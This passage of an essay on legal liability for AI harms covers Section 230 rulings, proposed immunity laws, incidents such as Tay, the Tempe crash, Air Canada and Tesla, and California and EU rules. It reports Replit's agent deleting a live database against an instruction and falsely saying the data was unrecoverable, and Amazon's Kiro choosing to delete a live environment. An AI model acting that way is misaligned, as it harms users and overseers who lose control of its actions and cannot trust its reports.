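A federal court in California considered the argument in *Bouck v. Meta*. Swindlers had used Facebook advertisements to persuade people to buy Chinese penny stocks, whose price then collapsed. The victims said that Meta's advertising tool had used the swindlers' ideas to generate new text and images for the advertisements. In March 2026 the judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the advertisements without the swindlers' inspiration, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

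On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a nearly identical case, because those victims had complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long followed Section 230, says one can read the *Bouck* ruling as leaving newly generated text largely outside the statute.

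Meta had also argued that it did not know the advertisements were fraudulent, because software had reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and so could not plead ignorance. Goldman complains that the judge dealt too quickly with the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. If other judges follow Seeborg, a company that uses AI to do its checks will still be to blame for what the AI misses.

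A defendant without immunity can still win. In June Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* victims' suit against Meta, leaving them with nothing. The argument that Meta had helped write the lies had defeated its immunity, but it also made the case one about false statements in the sale of securities, and a federal statute barred the victims from bringing that kind of claim under state law.

Other rulings fit the same pattern. Crowell & Moring cites a 2024 decision, *Ryan v. X*, under which a company keeps its protection if it uses generative AI only to moderate its users' posts. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) reports that a court denied protection to LiveRamp, a data company that assembled dossiers on people, because it was at least partly responsible for developing them. An AI summary of a person is similar to such a dossier.

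Google has also lost early rounds in two defamation cases. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September another judge let part of James Keene's suit proceed. Keene served 17 months for a cannabis crime, but he says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued, among other defences, that readers should not take an AI Overview as a statement of fact and that Keene had to show actual malice, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. These are ordinary libel defences, so the case does not count as a defeat for Section 230.

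Keene's amended complaint of 14 October alleges that the false statements continued into late September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). This matters because a company that keeps publishing after a warning looks more culpable under ordinary libel law, whereas the warning would have made no difference under *Zeran*.

Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, in *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), say courts are becoming more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases early on the basis of Section 230 immunity. A trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case does not bind other courts, so appeals courts could still reverse the trend.

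### The German ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has given a fuller answer under different law. On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court held Google directly responsible for what its AI Overviews said about two publishing companies (LG München I, 2026).

In January somebody had searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps, invented phone calls and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages made the connection, including a law firm's warning that the overview cited as a source.

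Google argued that it was running a search engine, whose operator, under German case law, must act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The court saw the AI overview as different because it was in Google's own words and structure, it contained claims that the sources did not, and Google could check it against those sources without contacting anyone. The court also reasoned that search engines need special protection because people could not use the internet without them but can manage without AI summaries.

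Google also said that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a newspaper is liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it, and that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every answer. The court was also concerned that giving Google a search engine's protection might leave nobody liable for the falsehood, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those sites had not made.

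The court's reasoning resembles the *Roommates.com* test, but its ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. The court issued a temporary injunction against Google, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. German law did not require the publishers to prove that Google was at fault.

Google was both the developer and the deployer, so the court did not have to choose between them. It held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms. If a newspaper added another company's model to its website, the newspaper would offer the model to users, but the developer would have most of the influence over its algorithms.

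Google told The Decoder that the great majority of its AI Overviews are accurate and that people can verify them (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google announced an appeal but then settled, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

The regional court in Aachen followed Munich in September. A doctor had complained that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, attributed another man's suspension and criminal conviction to him. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google refused to act even after a lawyer's letter. In a trademark dispute over imitation perfumes, a Berlin court had meanwhile treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results, but the overview in that case had repeated its sources accurately. This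 difference in the facts helps reconcile the decisions, though their reasoning is harder to reconcile.

### Immunity written for AI

Section 230 probably doesn't cover most generated text, so developers who want protection from liability will need a new law. A closer precedent for such a law is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which Congress passed after cities sued gun manufacturers over shootings.

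The 2005 law bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns for harm caused by someone else's criminal use of them. It makes exceptions, including one for a seller who knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. It also allows suits over defective designs, but not where a criminal deliberately fired the weapon. In that case the statute treats the crime as the "sole proximate cause" of the harm, meaning the only cause that counts in law. Congress thus wrote one causal story, in Stone's sense, into the statute and barred juries from considering another.

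The exception for violations of marketing laws let families of children murdered at the Newtown school in 2012 sue the gun maker Remington, whose insurers paid them $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American manufacturers over guns it said were reaching drug cartels.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is more limited. It would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its AI to serve a client and makes a mistake. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works and where it fails, and keep them up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection. The professional would remain liable under existing law. The bill has not become law.

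Gary Marcus writes in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability when people use a model to cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The bill was still a proposal when he wrote. Marcus, a persistent critic of OpenAI, considers this support nearly the opposite of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023. The thresholds are striking because most liability rules become stricter as the potential harm grows.

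In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a non-binding legislative framework that recommends stopping states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The wording fits malicious use well but fits unauthorised agent action badly, because no third party has broken the law when an agent exceeds an honest user's instructions.

Other proposals would take immunity away. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which, according to *Fortune* (2025), would exclude generative AI from the 1996 law's immunity. Senator Ted Cruz objected when Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote. *Fortune* also reports that Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 in defending a suit over harm to a young user, so the bill might only have confirmed what some companies already assumed.

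Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would repeal Section 230 entirely after two years and expose developers to claims for negligence and strict liability, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would count as a developer. Blackburn released the text as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026 and had not introduced it by 24 March. Other senators wrote new liability bills that autumn.

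The proposals would treat the bank theft very differently.

| Proposal | Could the 1,100 customers sue the model's developer? |
|---|---|
| A law modelled on the gun-makers' act | Probably not, because the contractor's crime would be the only legal cause |
| RISE Act | Yes, under ordinary law, since no professional was advising a client |
| Illinois bill | Yes, under ordinary law, since $2 million is far below the threshold |
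| White House framework | Unclear. It depends on whether Congress counts a private suit as a state penalty |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Yes, under ordinary law, with no Section 230 defence |
| Blackburn's draft | Yes, under new federal claims, and possibly for the whole sum |

### What a shield would change

Supporters of immunity say it built the American internet. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that Section 230, along with lenient copyright and privacy rules, gave American companies an advantage over rivals in Europe and Asia. The timing fits, but America also had more venture capital and a larger single market, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from the law. YouTube is a counterexample. Section 230 has never covered copyright, yet YouTube grew enormously under a weaker rule that protects a site only if it removes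 infringing videos after a complaint.

Much of Section 230's benefit came from ending lawsuits before they became expensive, and that benefit is now shrinking. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) calls this a huge change. Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms can no longer appeal immediately when a judge denies them immunity, and that small services will suffer along with large ones.

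AI companies need legal immunity less than websites did in 1996, since they have raised vast sums without any settled immunity. The original reason for excusing websites also applies less to them. AOL could not read every message that strangers posted, but a developer trains its model and can test it before release, even though it can't read every answer. Schneier estimates that an error rate of about 10% across Google's five trillion yearly searches would produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes a summary for every search, but even a small fraction of it would be more than any staff could review.

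If the developer were immune, the bank's customers would sue the bank for their money, since the contractor has disappeared. The bank would then have a good reason to secure its passwords, but it could not retrain the model, and the developer, which could, would have less financial reason to do so. A large bank might refuse to buy the product unless the developer promised to cover its losses, while a small firm would have to accept the developer's standard terms.

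Section 230 could instead protect a chatbot's deployer but not its developer. A company that puts another firm's chatbot on its website might argue that the developer's model is "another information content provider". The argument would be weaker if the company had written the chatbot's standing instructions, because it would then be partly responsible for the answers.

When Senator Dick Durbin asked Altman in 2023 what Section 230 had taught the industry, Altman said that companies like his bore a lot of responsibility, and that users and the businesses building on the models did too. Similar immunity for AI developers would keep them out of most lawsuits, but politicians might still blame them. Platforms have had immunity for thirty years, and senators of both parties blame them anyway, partly because they have it. Marcus lists six senators who introduced a bill to end Section 230, including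 Lindsey Graham and Amy Klobuchar, though he also cites a forecast that gives the bill a 1% chance of becoming law.

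## Early failures charged to deployers and operators, 2016–2026

Between 2016 and 2026, AI developers mostly escaped blame for failures, even though no special law gave them immunity. Customers, judges and often the companies themselves blamed the business that had deployed the system or the person operating it.

### Tay and the Tempe crash

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it and would repeat a sentence on request. Some users organised to feed it racist material, and it began praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

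Microsoft's first statement about its chatbot Tay blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse it. The next day Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised in a blog post. He still described a coordinated attack, but said Microsoft had overlooked the weakness it exploited and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Microsoft had both developed and deployed Tay, so Lee had no other developer or deployer to blame. The main penalty for Microsoft was embarrassment, and its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics.

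On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car travelling at 39 miles per hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found failures by both the driver and the company. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was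 roughly 70 feet away. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision, so any emergency response was left to Vasquez. She had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up a second before the crash.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", Fortune (2019) reported. It had stopped sending a second employee in each car. The NTSB found that Uber rarely checked its recordings to see whether drivers were watching the road.

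The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal (2019). All six of the NTSB's recommendations went to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

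The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber, so it passed the file to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

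Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver of an autonomous Uber, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

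Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and the governor stopped the company's tests in Arizona, but the only person convicted of a crime over the death was an Uber employee.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's position is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose automation normally did most of the flying.

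The term fits Vasquez only in part. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That seems too generous, since she needed to watch the road more than she needed fast reflexes. Investigators found that she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said it was playing on another phone while she read a work messaging program, but in either case she was not looking ahead.

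Yet the NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works, so Uber could have foreseen it and guarded against it. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time. Vasquez was careless, but Uber had designed her job in a way that made carelessness likely, and a criminal court could deal only with her share of the blame.

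The hypothetical bank could have created the same problem by trying to be careful and requiring a clerk to approve every transfer its agent made. To send $2 million in sums under $10,000, the agent would have needed more than 200 approvals in one night. A tired clerk who clicked "approve" each time would be the obvious person to dismiss the next morning. Some experiments suggest that people do tend to blame the human when a human and an AI system act together in this way.

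### Bad information from chatbots, 2023–2024

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its helpline and planned to rely partly on a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline's staff had recently voted to unionize. That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist, reported that Tessa had given her dieting advice. It had also suggested that she buy skin calipers to measure her body fat and told her where to find them, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. NEDA dismissed her complaint in a statement, then deleted the statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, and took Tessa down.

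NEDA and Cass, the company that ran Tessa, then blamed each other. Researchers had tested a version of Tessa that could give only prewritten replies, but Cass had since added a feature that generated new ones. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would never have approved it, according to WYSU (2023). In a statement quoted in Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

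Only the contract could show who was right. If NEDA's version is correct, a deployer can take the public blame for a change it did not know its supplier had made. The dispute did not extend beyond Cass to whoever had trained the generative part of the system.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline in New York after a metal serving cart hit his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used OpenAI's ChatGPT to research a March 2023 filing and cited court decisions that it had invented. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find them, Schwartz assumed that ChatGPT had a source he lacked. He later testified, "I just never thought it could be made up."

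Judge Kevin Castel did not object to the use of AI as such, but reasoned in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that existing court rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He also found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. After he ordered them to produce the cases, they supplied excerpts of the fake opinions, and to get more time LoDuca falsely said he was on holiday. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April. According to LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023), he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author. The order imposed no penalty on OpenAI, which wasn't a party to the case.

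Schwartz was not in a moral crumple zone, because nobody had assigned him to supervise a machine he couldn't control. He had as much time as he needed, knew of free websites where he could look up a case, and had already failed to find one of the decisions.

Jake Moffatt, a customer of Air Canada, had less reason to check a chatbot's answer. On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot said that travellers could claim its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

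Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports often present the tribunal's paraphrase as the airline's own words. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers need not check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

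Rivers never named the company that made the chatbot, and Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The case is still useful because its reasoning does not depend on the technology, though a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

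### Deletions and outages, 2025–2026

Once AI agents could act on their own, companies had to explain damage that no employee had directly chosen to cause. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing it. He told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission. It then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and incorrectly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin was able to recover it.

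Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the deployer's share of responsibility. He publicly called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and offered a refund. He did not blame Lemkin or the companies whose models Replit used, which included Anthropic. Replit began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The agent ignored an instruction partly because of how the model was trained, but Anthropic faced no public penalty for it.

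Amazon, by contrast, blamed an outage in December 2025 on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Financial Times had reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that only a tool for tracking cloud costs had failed, in one region, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

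Amazon's account and the Financial Times's have more in common than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times said that Amazon's systems gave the agent the same permissions as its operator, and that nobody had to approve the change. In either case, a second check might have prevented the outage, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon's denial is harder to accept where it treats the agent's choice as irrelevant. A misplaced permission allowed the deletion, but according to the newspaper, Kiro chose to make the change by deleting everything.

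Employees told the newspaper that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a customer-facing cloud service, and later said that the claim of a second event affecting its cloud business was "entirely false".

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website suffered four serious failures in one week, one lasting six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. The document shows that someone at Amazon suspected AI had contributed, but it doesn't prove that AI did.

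Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon classed this as user error by an engineering team and described the cause as "unrelated to AI". This is a clear, if mild, case of a moral crumple zone, because the engineer's error was to believe the AI tool's mistaken advice. Amazon also admitted that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

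Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer this account, since it sells Kiro to other companies. Replit also sells an agent, but the user harmed in its case was a well-known investor who had described each day of the trial in public. The engineers at Amazon were employees, and the company's published statements did not include their side.

### The Tesla jury

A Florida jury reached a more divided result in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

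The case against McGee was at least as strong as the one against Vasquez. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and he accepted that he was at fault. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car of that time could have prevented it. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much, which McGee testified he had done.

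The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury in the Tesla case could divide responsibility by percentage, whereas the criminal court in Vasquez's case could only decide whether Vasquez was guilty. The Tesla plaintiffs also had enough at stake to pay for years of litigation and a forensic search of the car's computer, which lawyers would not undertake over a C$800 air fare. Their expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

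### Why developers were seldom blamed

In most of these cases the victim had dealt only with the deployer. Moffatt had bought a ticket from Air Canada and had no need to know who had supplied the chatbot. Under American law the result would often be the same. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) explains that a leading restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its software acted on its own.

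The sums were also too small to justify further legal action. Air Canada could have tried to recover the money from its supplier, but having a lawyer read the contract would have cost more than the C$812.02 the airline was ordered to pay. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Nobody in such a case demands to see how a developer trained or tested its model, so evidence against the developer never comes out.

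Existing rules made the human error easy to identify. Lawyers must check their citations, drivers must watch the road, and companies are supposed to limit who can delete a live system. A judge can apply these rules quickly. No equally familiar rule covered how often a model may invent a court case or how reliably it must obey an order to stop, so a complaint about the model would have needed expert witnesses and a new standard. Much of the blame was still fair, because the lawyers in Castel's case had lied and Amazon's permissions were too broad.

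Suppliers' contracts strengthened the tendency. Dickinson Wright quotes updated commercial terms from an unnamed company, one of the biggest builders of agents, that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under such a clause, the hypothetical bank would struggle to recover its $2 million from the developer even if the model's training had been at fault. Suppliers accept some risks when customers demand it. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised many business customers to cover copyright claims over their models' output.

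A clause like that binds only the companies that agree to it. The bank's 1,100 customers signed nothing with the developer, so they could still sue it. They would probably find that easier than Moffatt would have, because they could pool their claims.

### Whether a disaster would change the pattern

These cases became famous because newspapers found them striking, and they are a poor guide to how often developers pay. A developer that compensated a large customer would probably do so under a confidentiality agreement, and nobody outside would hear of it. In Tay and the Tempe crash, the developer and the deployer were also the same company, so Uber could shift blame to an employee but not to a separate firm. Amazon both built and used Kiro, although it had launched the product on Anthropic's models, and its public argument was about its own staff and settings. A separate developer might have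 shared the blame in the remaining four cases, Tessa, *Mata*, *Moffatt* and Replit, although it is not clear that Tessa or *Moffatt* involved one. None of the four involved a large proven loss.

After a disaster, the deployer might be unable to pay. If an agent emptied a million savings accounts, a mid-sized bank would fail, and the customers' lawyers would look for a richer defendant. Families have already sued developers over deaths linked to chatbots, though these developers usually run the products as well. Carelessness by the deployer is also a weaker explanation when the same model fails at many banks at once. Those banks would have lawyers and lobbyists, and a contract that stopped them from suing the developer would be much less likely to stop them from complaining to Congress.

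The Tempe crash is a reason for caution, because somebody died and prosecutors still charged the driver rather than Uber. Arizona's governor had acted against the company much sooner, suspending its tests eight days after the crash, more than a year and a half before the NTSB named a probable cause. His order was in effect a limit on deployment. It restricted where Uber could run its cars but left the company free to keep improving the software. By the end of 2018 Uber was testing on public roads again, in Pittsburgh.

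## Regulating models or their uses, 2023–2026

In the early cases, judges and prosecutors assigned responsibility after the harm had occurred. Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers in California, Colorado and the European Union tried to decide in advance who should have to prevent such harm. They disagreed mainly over whether to regulate the model, and therefore its developer, or the ways deployers and users apply it.

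### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, would also count as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations at a cost above $10 million.

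The bill required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

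Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a crime that a model committed with little human oversight. The $2 million theft at the invented bank would have fallen far below the $500 million threshold, though the same agent might have reached it with 250 thefts of that size.

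SB 1047 only partly limited training. A developer did not need the state's permission to train a larger model. But the release rules also applied to internal use other than training and evaluating the model, so a developer could not avoid them by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

The state's attorney general could sue for damages and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for a penalty based on the cost of the computing power used in training. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million if the computing power cost $100 million. The bill also voided contract terms that passed this liability on to customers.

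### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in TIME that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he wrote, and its manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. He therefore thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He preferred measures against particular abuses, such as deepfake pornography and fake product reviews.

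Last and Lekas (2024) took opposite sides on the bill in a pair of *Los Angeles Times* articles. Paul Lekas, of a software industry association, compared the bill to halting production of a medicine because somebody had overdosed on it. He also pointed out that there were no universally accepted technical standards for measuring the risks of frontier models. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, replied that cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons were already illegal, but that the law lacked a way to prevent them.

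About 80 academics, many of them doctoral students, made a similar reply to Ng in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that anyone who deploys AI in a dangerous setting should bear responsibility for it, but asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to inflict massive damage. In such a case there may be no product to inspect and no deployer to regulate. They wanted the cost to fall on the "actors best placed to prevent the harm". Marcus's *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* makes a comparison with explosives, whose makers must follow rules on manufacturing, distribution and sales.

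Ng's analogy works well for everyday harms such as fake reviews, which a website can mostly prevent better than the model's developer can. It works less well for weapons, because a sufficiently capable model might supply the expertise that a criminal lacks, whereas a motor contributes almost nothing to the design of a bomb. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and it required reasonable care, a lower standard than the guarantee Ng described. Lekas's point about standards is harder to answer, because a developer might not learn what counted as reasonable care until a court examined its conduct after a disaster.

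Wiener told Lawfare (2024) that existing law already exposed developers to much broader liability than his bill would. If he was right, the bill's main change was to add duties that applied before anyone was harmed. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. U.S. senators wrote liability bills two years later.

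### Newsom's veto and SB 53

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

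These objections support different policies. If small models can be dangerous, the state should perhaps regulate more models, but if the setting matters most, it should regulate uses. Newsom did not choose between these policies in his message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

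Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. Despite what he had written about thresholds, the law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It dropped the training-cost test and placed the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, although the definition of an incident excludes many break-ins by AI agents.

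SB 53 left out most of SB 1047's stronger requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the duties before training, the shutdown capability and the annual independent audits among those dropped. One draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed them to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 does not prohibit developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. California still regulates developers, mainly by requiring them to disclose their precautions and follow them.

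### Providers and deployers in the EU

In 2023, European governments argued over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. The European Commission's 2021 first draft of the AI Act had classified AI systems by use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament also wanted to place duties on developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 and proposed that the law regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct. The final Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both.

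The Act calls a model's developer its provider. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

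A deployer's duties depend mostly on how it uses a system. A company that uses a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs. These duties take effect later than the Act's rules for models.

A deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose an employer buys a general chatbot for writing emails and sets it up to rank job applicants. The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet requirements on risk management and accuracy that did not apply to the seller. The seller must help by providing technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

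The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a separate test for changes to the model itself. A company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider of it if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. SB 1047 had set a similar threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30% of its 10²⁶ threshold for original training.

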